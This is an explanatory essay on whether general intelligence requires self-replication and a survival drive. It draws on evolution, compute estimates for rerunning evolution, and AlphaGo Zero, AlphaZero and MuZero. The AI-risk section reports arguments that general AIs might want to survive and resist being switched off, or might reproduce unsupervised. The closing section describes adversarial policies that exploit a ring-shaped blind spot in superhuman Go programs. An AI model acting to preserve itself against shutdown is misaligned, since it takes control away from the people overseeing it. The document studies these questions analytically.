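# Are self-replication and a survival drive needed to produce general intelligence?

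## The argument and what "needed" could mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it, and they descend from organisms that survived long enough to reproduce. Some biologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers think general intelligence arises only in agents that copy themselves and must survive for a long time in a rich world, because survival then becomes the agents' own goal and drives what they learn. Other researchers see survival as one hard problem among many, and expect that a different hard problem could produce general intelligence just as well.

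The disagreement is easiest to see by comparing a program that learns to play Go with an animal that has to stay alive. After each game, the program receives a number, perhaps 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The next game starts with an empty board, so nothing that happened in the last one can hurt the program's position. A fox gets no score. It has to find food, keep warm, avoid dogs and feed its cubs within a single life, and one bad mistake can kill it.

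Some terms make the comparison more exact. The number that the Go program receives is a reward signal, which measures how well a learning system is doing. Training adjusts the system to increase it. A waiter's tips work in a similar way if he changes his habits to earn more of them. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, such as "take an umbrella when the sky is dark". An episode is one bounded run of a task, after which everything resets, like a round of noughts and crosses on a slate that the players then wipe clean. We need two more terms for the fox. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself with occasional errors that the copies inherit, such as a dandelion. Fitness is a variant's expected success at surviving and leaving copies. In a lawn mown every week, a dandelion that flowers close to the ground has higher fitness than a tall one.

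### The argument in five steps

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Replicators compete in a world that is rich (it holds many kinds of thing to find, use and avoid) and that lasts a long time.
2. The replicators that persist come to contain a goal of surviving.
3. That goal makes every skill worth learning, since almost any skill can help an agent stay alive in some situation.
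4. A reward that people design covers only what its designers thought of.
5. So training on designed rewards will not yield general intelligence.

*Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012) explains why steps 1 and 2 involve a whole population rather than a single agent rewarded for being alive. A reward for bare survival has only two values, "alive" and "dead". A single agent cannot learn from this reward because it has never been dead and so has no experience from which to predict that state. A population can, because some agents die and the rest go on copying themselves. Pain, pleasure and curiosity then act as shortcuts that let an individual learn what tends to kill it before it dies. An engineer could write such shortcuts into a reward by hand, but the agent would then be motivated to maximise the reward rather than to survive.

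*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest defence of step 3. An organism faces an indefinite number of features that might matter to it, and it has to pick out the relevant ones before it can reason about any of them. Which features are relevant depends on what the organism wants. Jaeger and colleagues trace wanting ultimately to fragility and mortality, because they argue that nothing would be good or bad for a being that could not die.

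Step 4 has a history in artificial evolution, where programmers breed candidate programs over many generations, usually by scoring each candidate and letting the best ones reproduce. Channon (1996), in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, proposed dropping the score. He saw two ways to reach intelligence, whether a human's or an ant's. One is to understand intelligence well enough to program it, which he did not believe anyone could fully do. The other is to build a system that outperforms its own specification, as natural evolution did without an explicit score. Channon and Damper, in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, argue that when people do the selecting, they can select only for what they have specified.

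Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion does not follow. Steps 1 to 3 describe one route to general intelligence, and step 4 describes a limit on another. Step 5 also requires assuming that no goal except survival makes every skill worth learning, and that the abilities needed to earn a reward never go beyond what its designers had in mind. That last assumption looks doubtful. A designer can write a reward for winning at Go in one line without foreseeing any good strategy. *Reward is enough*, a DeepMind paper that TechTalks quotes, builds on this difference between what a reward specifies and what it takes to earn it.

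### Three claims that can come apart

The argument also bundles together three claims, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

The selection claim is about the mind's history. It holds that the mind must be built by survival selection, in which variants persist or vanish by living, dying and copying, with no score assigned to them. Channon and Damper come close to this claim, as do Schmidgall and Hays, whose *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) replaces reward with survival and copying in a set of experiments.

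The drive claim is that a general intelligence must have a survival drive, meaning its own goal of continuing to exist, wherever that goal came from. Jaeger and colleagues hold this for living things. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) defends a closely related claim, that organisms act on their own behalf, while an algorithm's objectives always trace back to the people who programmed it.

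The world claim is that general intelligence needs rich, long-lasting surroundings, whether or not anything in them dies or copies itself. Karpathy partly supports this in *The space of minds* when he connects the generality of animals to the many different tasks they face, though he adds that failure at any of them means death.

Cases that separate the claims are easy to find. Dandelions have as long a history of selection for survival as humans do, but they have no goals in the ordinary sense. Selection might also give an animal hunger, fear and curiosity without giving it the goal of continuing to exist.

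A survival drive without selection is also conceivable. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), describes an imaginary robot whose skills fade unless it practises them, but which can overheat when it does, so it has to keep balancing the two risks. Di Paolo thinks a machine like this, with a body whose parts depend on one another and could fail, would care about its own existence. His description doesn't require the robot to have ancestors or offspring.

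In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) imagine an agent in a rich world where its survival is not at stake. The agent is a language model (a neural network that learned to predict text) with internet access, files to use as memory and the ability to write its own tools. A human partner sets it goals, such as earning a certain sum of money by a certain date. Computing power and energy are free, so the agent never has to work to keep itself running. Ma and Narayanan think it could in principle complete tasks as complex as its human partner could. Nobody has shown this by argument alone, but the case is at least coherent, and nothing in it replicates or struggles to stay alive.

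### Sufficient, helpful and necessary

"Needed" is ambiguous, and much of the dispute depends on what it means. A lit match is sufficient to start a fire in dry straw, but it isn't necessary, because a magnifying glass in strong sun also works. Oxygen is necessary. Bellows are neither necessary nor sufficient, but they help.

Survival selection has led to general intelligence at least once, in humans, but it is not sufficient to produce it everywhere. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, and that cleverer species have not been more likely to survive mass extinctions. The human case is also weaker evidence for sufficiency than it seems. Richard Ngo's essay *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* notes that only generally intelligent beings could ask where general intelligence comes from, so they would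 find that it had arisen in their own past however rarely that happens.

Some of the argument's advocates make only the weaker claim that survival selection is helpful. Channon wrote in a chapter heading that artificial intelligence "calls for" evolutionary emergence, but he told readers he meant that it "would be very well served by" it, not that it "needs" it. On the other side, Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires a body, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems that have one, because a complex enough simulated world is so hard to make.

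Step 5 depends on a claim of necessity, which could be of at least three kinds. One is necessity by definition. Daeyeol Lee, the neuroscientist whose book is the subject of The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), defines intelligence as a capacity that life uses for its own self-replication. Under that definition, no machine could refute the drive claim by solving problems for other people, because its abilities would not count as intelligence. That is a legitimate use of the word, but we can't infer from it what such a machine could do.

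"Needed" could also mean necessary in principle. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can solve the problem of relevance, because algorithms work inside a formal world where somebody has already defined every problem. Their argument also counts against attempts to breed intelligence in a computer. If they are right, a population of self-copying programs can't solve the problem any more than the Go program can, because both consist of algorithms.

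The last sense of "needed" is practical, meaning that other routes to general intelligence may exist but nobody will find them. Channon's pessimism about programming intelligence by hand fits this sense, as does Ngo's "hard paths hypothesis" that few training environments lead straightforwardly to general intelligence. This reading seems the most useful because experience can provide evidence against it.

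### What would refute each claim

A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. For the selection claim, that would be a generally intelligent system produced by some other process, such as training on a reward that people designed. A defender might reply that survival selection produced the people who designed the system and wrote any text it learned from. This is true, but every machine that humans build will have humans in its history, so no such machine could refute a version of the claim that counts human ancestry. That version also gives no reason to build self-replication into the machine.

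The counterexample to the drive claim would be a general intelligence that does not have its own survival as a goal in itself. This is harder to observe, because an agent that resists being switched off halfway through a job may only want to finish the job. A more informative test is whether the agent still acts to stay in operation once the work is done and nothing else depends on its doing so. If it consistently does not, even though it easily could, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

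The world claim would be refuted if a system trained only in a small world with short episodes, such as Go, then mastered quite different kinds of tasks. The evidence Ngo reviews points against this happening. Researchers once thought of chess, Go and the video game StarCraft as hallmarks of intelligence, but training on each gave skill at that game and little else. Yet in the comments under his essay, Ngo agreed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had moved him towards thinking that the environment matters less than he had supposed. How far GPT-3 weakens the claim depends partly on what counts as a rich world. A huge collection of text has rich content, but nothing in it persists or responds to what the system does, so "rich" and "long-lasting" may need separate tests.

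### Why it matters for AI risk

According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), whether an agent must form its own goals to be generally intelligent is among the most contested questions in the field, partly because machines with persistent goals of their own would be much harder to align with what people intend. If the drive claim is true, every general AI would have a wish to survive, which engineers could not remove without losing the generality, and so would have its own motive to resist being switched off. It might also serve people poorly. Di Paolo used to tell his students that a truly autonomous robot would probably refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

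If general intelligence doesn't require a survival drive, people might build a general AI without one. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun expect this. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, they argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself, and that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they didn't go through natural selection. Boudry (2026) agrees in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, arguing that we can't infer self-preservation from an AI's goals unless people breed AIs under blind selection.

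That proviso shows why the selection claim matters in its own right. If it is true, anyone who wants general AI has to breed replicators, and *The Selfish Machine* warns that superintelligent AIs that reproduce without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Lee finds the same premise reassuring, writing that as long as computers do not physically reproduce themselves, humans will stay in control of them.

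His comfort depends on the assumption that only replicators acquire survival as a goal. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to do what we asked of it. If Hinton is right, an AI could come to protect itself even if the drive claim is false and nobody bred it.

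## Biological evolution, the one process known to have produced general intelligence

Before people built AI, the only known general intelligence was human. It came from roughly four billion years of organisms copying themselves and dying, without anyone writing a reward for it. This is the best evidence for the argument that general intelligence requires self-replication and a survival drive, because it happened, while most of the other support is reasoning about what could happen.

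In his book *Birth of Intelligence*, Daeyeol Lee builds a theory on this history, defining intelligence by how it serves life's self-replication. According to The Next Web, he compares two life forms by asking which can replicate by solving harder problems in a wider range of places. Bacteria and trees are intelligent by this definition, though less so than a fox.

Lee describes two loops. In the outer loop, genes change over generations. Bacteria and plants have only this loop. Their genes fix how they respond to food or light, so their behaviour improves no faster than their genes do. Animals with nervous systems also have an inner loop, in which each individual learns from reward during its own life. An individual can learn to pursue a reward that does nothing for its genes, as an addict does. But Lee points out that brains which stop their genes from replicating tend to die out.

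Still, Shulman and Bostrom note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that human evolution shows that artificial evolution is one possible way to produce intelligence, but not that it is the only way or the easiest. Until recently, there was no other process to compare evolution with.

### Most survivors have no brain

The Earth holds some 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, about 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. Nearly everything that has survived natural selection did so without a brain. Selection favours whatever leaves copies of itself, and intelligence is only sometimes the best way to do that.

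Shulman and Bostrom explain that better brains use more energy and often take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. Very deadly surroundings reduce those benefits, because an animal that will probably die soon has little time to use what it learns. This is a problem for the argument that the need to survive drives learning. Some danger may well drive it, but a great deal of danger favours animals that breed fast and rely on instinct.

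A rich and long-lasting world, which a defender can say the argument also requires, can't be the whole explanation either, because bacteria live on the same planet as we do. Something about an organism's body and way of life must also make learning useful.

### Crows, octopuses and apes

Other animals are clever too, which makes human intelligence look less like a fluke. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses use tools, remember, and communicate by sight. Elephants also use tools and have a sense of number.

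These cases are informative because the lineages split so long ago. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago, and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million. So complex learning and tool use evolved several times from simple beginnings. Apes are the cleverest of our relatives, but they are weaker evidence because our brains share most of their evolutionary history with theirs. The line leading to chimpanzees split from ours only about 6 million years ago.

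None of these other lineages reached human-level intelligence. In slides on the same question, Shulman leaves three explanations open:

- Human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from there. Perhaps the first species to get that far takes over the role of dominant tool-user and prevents others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and no other hominid is left.
- There is a hard step between the crow's level and ours.
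- The common ancestor was lucky, and had a kind of brain that later evolution could easily extend.

Eyes show how the last of these could be true. They evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in anatomy, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins and control genes that the lineages' common ancestor already had. Intelligent lineages might likewise have all relied on some obscure feature of early nervous systems.

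### What our own existence can tell us

Reasoning from human evolution has a deeper problem, an observation selection effect, which Ngo's remark about who gets to ask the question touched on. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence is not hard to evolve, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, it takes so much luck that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet.

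How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, here all the people God created. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 0.01, if it landed tails. Since the coin was fair, the probability of heads is now 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with many observers. This gives tails an initial advantage of 100 to 1, which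 your room number exactly cancels, so heads and tails are equally likely.

If the group is "evolved intelligent beings", self-sampling makes human existence no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, since every member of the group comes from a planet where it did. Self-indication makes human existence overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even opposing evidence of a trillion trillion to one would barely weaken that conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom admit that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. Self-indication would also make you certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, as long as you initially gave that a probability above zero.

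If you don't accept self-indication, you need evidence from facts that could have been otherwise without preventing us from existing. The intelligence of octopuses and crows qualifies, because neither animal is our ancestor. Observers could easily have evolved on a planet without clever molluscs, so finding some here is a reason to think that such intelligence evolves readily once nervous systems exist. It isn't evidence about how lucky the first nervous system was, because nervous systems evolved only once, before these lineages split from ours, and we could not have existed without them.

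The timing of evolution also escapes this selection effect, at least in part. Robin Hanson, whose calculation Shulman and Bostrom report, imagines people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. We hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour, but in the successful runs all the hard locks take about the same time, and about that much time is left at the end.

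The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so intelligence appeared about four fifths of the way through that total period. If intelligence required *n* hard steps, each unlikely to happen within the life of the planet, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears at least as early as it did here is then about 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred. So there could have been a handful of hard steps, but not hundreds, and under this model at most one could have occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

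The same dates are also evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved in much less than four billion years, we should be surprised to have arrived so late.

Once animals have nervous systems, selection for survival seems to produce crow-like intelligence fairly reliably. We don't know how much luck evolution needed to produce nervous systems, or to go beyond crow-like intelligence.

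So far this has treated evolution as a single process. Splitting it in two changes what engineers might have to copy.

### The search and the learner

When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, two algorithms are at work. The inner algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves. The outer algorithm edits the inner one so that its moves improve. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes human origins in the same terms: natural selection is the outer algorithm, and the brain, which learns and acts, is the inner one. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

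These are close to Lee's two loops, but Byrnes draws a different conclusion from them. He thinks people can write the inner algorithm directly. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained program. Natural selection has no counterpart because engineers design the algorithm instead. They would also have to supply the rewards, which selection also produced in animals.

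Byrnes bases part of his case on the small size of the genome, which contains less than a gigabyte of information, while the human neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections. He concedes that counting connections overstates how much a brain stores, but still concludes that people learn almost everything they know after conception. In his view, evolution mainly produced a way of learning, and he expects a good one to rest on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once will probably turn up again.

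He argues that automated search is best for finding programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks is one example, since it has to capture a lot of detail about their shapes and colours. Learning algorithms, by contrast, have simple principles but take a lot of time and compute to run. If each candidate had to build up an understanding of the world from nothing, one trial might take months. Instead of waiting for thousands of trials, programmers would study each result and work out what to change, much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds rather than evolving aeroplane designs.

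One commenter on the essay objected that an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that people had already invented. Byrnes answered that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information. The researchers had written the rest of the system and had deliberately included that method among the options.

GPT-3 is a harder case for Byrnes. Its training adjusted billions of numbers to predict text, and the trained model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Nobody programmed that ability, so an automated search had already produced a learner of some kind. Byrnes thought this kind of learning couldn't go far, because building new ideas on other new ideas requires lasting changes to the network, just as learning linear algebra requires lasting changes in a brain. A commenter replied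 that an external memory might work just as well.

They also disagreed about efficiency. Byrnes expects a learner found by automated search to run perhaps orders of magnitude slower than one written by people, since it would have to build everything out of whatever operations its network happens to use. One critic expected a slowdown of well under tenfold. That critic thought the evidence had raised the likely number of operations needed for a fully automated approach from about 10²⁸ to 10³³, but had not ruled the approach out.

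Whichever side is right, the learning algorithm can be produced without anything having to survive. If Byrnes is right, people can write it, and if the critics are right, an automated search that scores its candidates can find it. Most of the searches the critics mention do score their candidates, as does the training of GPT-3. Defending the selection claim would require a reason why only a search without a score could find such an algorithm, and none of the commenters offers one.

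Human generality may depend on culture as well as on genes and brains. Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes much of it to culture. Pope roughly assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. He calculates that even if humans pass on only one part in 10,000, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. If he is right, much of the breadth of human ability came from teaching and accumulated knowledge, which an AI can get from people without having ancestors of its own.

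### What it would cost to run evolution again

Someone who accepts the selection claim could still hope to repeat evolution inside a computer. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation that would take, as one of several guesses at the requirements of transformative AI. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her working, which multiplies three numbers:

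- **Time:** the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- **Population:** the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with about 10²¹ alive at any moment.
- **Computation per animal:** each worm's neurons do the equivalent of about 10⁴ arithmetic operations a second.

The product is 10⁴¹ operations. As of September 2025, the largest training run with a published estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Rerunning evolution would take 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much, or 200 trillion Grok 4s. Training runs keep growing, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites a rate of 3.6 times a year. At that rate the gap would close in about 26 years, though it is hard to see how anyone could keep that up for so long. (The same article puts Cotra's estimate at 10⁴⁵, which doesn't match her working.)

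An earlier estimate by Shulman and Bostrom shows how uncertain such figures are. They estimated that simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about how much detail each simulated neuron needs.

Cotra's figure could be far too low. It covers only the animals' neurons, and Sempere objects that a simulation also needs a world for the animals to respond to. He suggests that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second. Cotra's 10²⁵ operations a second could run one copy of the game for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, so adding a world of that quality would only double the total. But if every worm's surroundings took as much computation as a copy of Minecraft, the world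 would take 50 million times as much as the neurons. The selection effect could raise the figure further, because the figure describes one planet where evolution succeeded. If evolution fails on most such planets, engineers would have to simulate many of them.

The estimate could also be far too high. Much of evolution's selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid such waste, but they can't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Part of the reduction would come from artificial environments that select for abstract reasoning and problem-solving. That may be sensible engineering, but it reintroduces a designed goal, which cannot work according to the argument,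 so anyone who insists on selecting for survival alone can't count that part of the reduction.

Cotra also considered a much smaller figure, which Epoch AI describes as the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. At her rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is about 10²⁴ operations, well below what Grok 4 used. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that the evolution estimate assumes most of the computation goes into finding the learning algorithm, while the lifetime estimate assumes most of it goes into running that algorithm. If people can write the algorithm, or find it with a search that takes less computation, they don't need to repeat evolution's computation. In her forecast, Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of 10%.

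## Learning Go by self-play, and what that training leaves out

Training on a reward that people design is the main alternative to rerunning evolution, and its most famous success is in Go. Programs became far stronger than any human through self-play, in which a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. They had no stake in their own survival, and they learned nothing except Go. People who think intelligence requires survival can argue that the missing stake kept the programs narrow, but a simpler explanation is that Go is a limited environment and they trained on nothing else.

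In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to control more of the board, and a player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating expert players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself.

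### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The core of the program is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a board position and the moves that led to it, and produces two outputs. The first is a list of probabilities, *p*, for the possible next moves. The second is a value, *v*, between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

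The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search, which explores how the game might continue:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows a line of possible moves. At each point it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier lines reached through that move. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
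2. When the line arrives at a position the search has not examined before, the network evaluates it and supplies a new *p* and *v*.
3. The search uses this *v* to update *Q* for every move along the line, and then starts another line.

The bonus for a move is proportional to *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *T* is the total number of tries across all the moves available at that point. A move that the search has tried many times therefore gets little bonus, and the search keeps choosing it only if it has led to good results.

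After 1,600 lines, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program counts how often the search tried each move. Suppose there are three moves and the network gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search tried them 320, 1,120 and 160 times, so its probabilities, π, are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Looking ahead revealed that the second move is better than the network had estimated. Training then adjusts the network's first output toward π.

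The target for the second output is the result of the game. The program plays both sides until the game finishes, and the rules determine who won. Every position then gets a label, *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. This label is the reward signal, and it gives no partial credit for capturing stones or playing an elegant opening.

Training adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs were from their targets:

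*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The part with *z* and *v* penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is 0.8², or 0.64. With a value of 0.9, the penalty would have been only 0.01. The part with π and *p* penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. In the example with three moves it comes to 1.14, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The remaining part is a small penalty on large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

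The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which find better moves, and the network trains on those moves. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the program as its own teacher.

The training also included a contest that looks a little like natural selection. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next games to learn from. This was not survival selection, because people designed the contest and scored the networks.

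### Why an equal opponent helps

A program that played only beginners would soon win nearly every game, and the results would contain almost no information about which of its moves were good. The same would be true if it always lost to a master. If *q* is the chance of winning, a result scored as +1 or −1 has variance 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1 for evenly matched players but only about 0.04 for a player who wins 99% of the time.

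When a program plays a copy of itself, its chance of winning stays near one half however strong it becomes, because each improvement also strengthens its opponent. AlphaGo Zero therefore faced harder opposition as it learned, without anyone having to write harder exercises for it. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. At 19 hours it could judge which groups of stones would live or die. At 70 hours it played a balanced game with several battles at once, which white won by half a point.

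Self-play reproduces the part of evolution in which foxes and rabbits push each other to become faster, but without any deaths. The problems get harder but stay the same in kind, because every one is still a Go position.

In about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. After 36 hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for about 40 days on 29 million games. This network beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had learned from human games before self-play and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

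Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and came to prefer some that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early on. So step 4 of the survival argument, that a designed reward covers only what its designers thought of, is wrong about strategy, at least in Go.

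### What AlphaZero and MuZero changed

AlphaGo Zero still contained a few facts about Go. Its designers gave it the rules, including the scoring, and its training relied on the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. Its successor, AlphaZero, didn't use this symmetry, which chess lacks, and it allowed for draws by scoring them as 0. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, since one design learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

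AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than conventional programs. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, searched 70 million.

AlphaZero also dropped the contest between networks, the part of AlphaGo Zero's training that most resembled selection. It kept a single network, updated it continually, and always used the latest version for self-play. AlphaZero still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, so the contest was not essential. DeepMind changed other things too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the contest.

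AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the rules to work out what the board would look like after each move in a search. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, had to learn to predict the consequences of its moves instead. One part of its network converts what it observes into an internal summary, and another predicts how an action will change that summary and what reward will follow. The search runs on these predictions. MuZero learned to predict only what mattered for choosing moves: the reward, the value and the move probabilities. It did not learn to reconstruct future boards accurately. It matched AlphaZero's strength at board games and also learned 57 Atari video games. It still received the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game from the game itself.

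### Would survival supply what is missing?

MuZero shows that engineers can add missing features separately, so we can't determine what Go training lacks by looking at one program. For each feature, it helps to ask whether an agent would have to struggle for survival to acquire it or could learn it from a different task.

Most obviously, self-play in Go leaves out moves that can harm the program. Nothing on the board represents the computer it runs on, so the training gives the program no reason to protect itself. Training an agent to survive would, by definition, include actions that affect its existence, but so would training it on some ordinary tasks. If a warehouse robot breaks its arm, it can't move boxes tomorrow, so a reward for moving boxes already gives it a reason to be careful.

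It's also unclear whether real mortality would help an agent learn. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and trained on the losing side's positions as well as the winner's. If every defeat had destroyed the learner, losses could have led to improvement only through selection among its successors, which is much slower.

Go programs also train in separate games, or episodes. AlphaGo Zero's games lasted at most 722 moves, so it never had to save resources for next year, protect a reputation or live with an old mistake. Animals face all of these problems, but a struggle for survival doesn't guarantee a long life. Adult mayflies, for example, live for about a day. An agent that ran a farm for thirty years would get long, unbroken experience, even if its only reward were the size of each harvest.

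MuZero's training partly supplied a world whose rules are unknown, with no threat to MuZero's existence. That was a substantial step, because looking ahead with known rules adds so much to playing strength. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, while the full program reached 5,185. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) MuZero's worlds were still simple compared with a fox's. The rules of Go never change, and both players can see the whole board. Poker adds hidden information, and a market adds rules of thumb that stop working once other traders discover them, but neither requires a participant that can die.

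These programs also did not face many kinds of problem. AlphaZero's three games are weaker evidence of generality than they sound, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the chess network could not play Go. Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây* credits MuZero with transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one domain to another, but MuZero too learned each game from scratch. Only the learning algorithm, which people had written, carried over. Surviving in a forest would pose many kinds of problem, though surviving in a pond may pose few. The variety of the world matters more here than the threat of death, and designers can also provide variety by training one agent on many tasks in simulated worlds.

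Goals that the agent sets itself are the hardest item to assess. AlphaGo Zero could not decide to play for a beautiful position instead of a win. It could pursue intermediate aims, such as enclosing a corner, but only because they helped it win. Animals are also less free in this respect than they seem, because they did not choose the hunger and fear that natural selection gave them. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that an organism's goals are still its own, since they arise from its need to maintain a body that can fail. This is a real difference in where the goals come from, but it doesn't show that the organism can solve more kinds of problem. An agent rewarded for proving a difficult theorem would also have to invent goals along the way, such as proving a lemma that nobody had asked for.

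Survival guarantees a stake in one's own existence, but the other features depend on the world and the task. This supports the world claim better than the drive claim. A defender of the drive claim needs to show that such a stake does something no combination of long, varied and uncertain tasks can do.

### A weakness that self-play did not repair

Self-play training may leave out robustness. A Go program can keep a fatal blind spot for years, whereas an animal with one doesn't survive long after a predator finds the weakness.

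KataGo is a superhuman open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though they did not play Go well. In their most effective trick, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses a large part of the board. The same trick worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

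Self-play helps explain how such a strong player could have such a basic weakness. The training improves play in positions that arise when the program plays itself. If neither copy rates a ring as worth setting up, rings rarely form, and the training does little to correct the network's misjudgments of them. Even when a ring does form, the opposing copy may fail to exploit it because it misjudges the position in the same way. Playing an equal therefore makes the training harder only in the kinds of play that one of the copies already tries.

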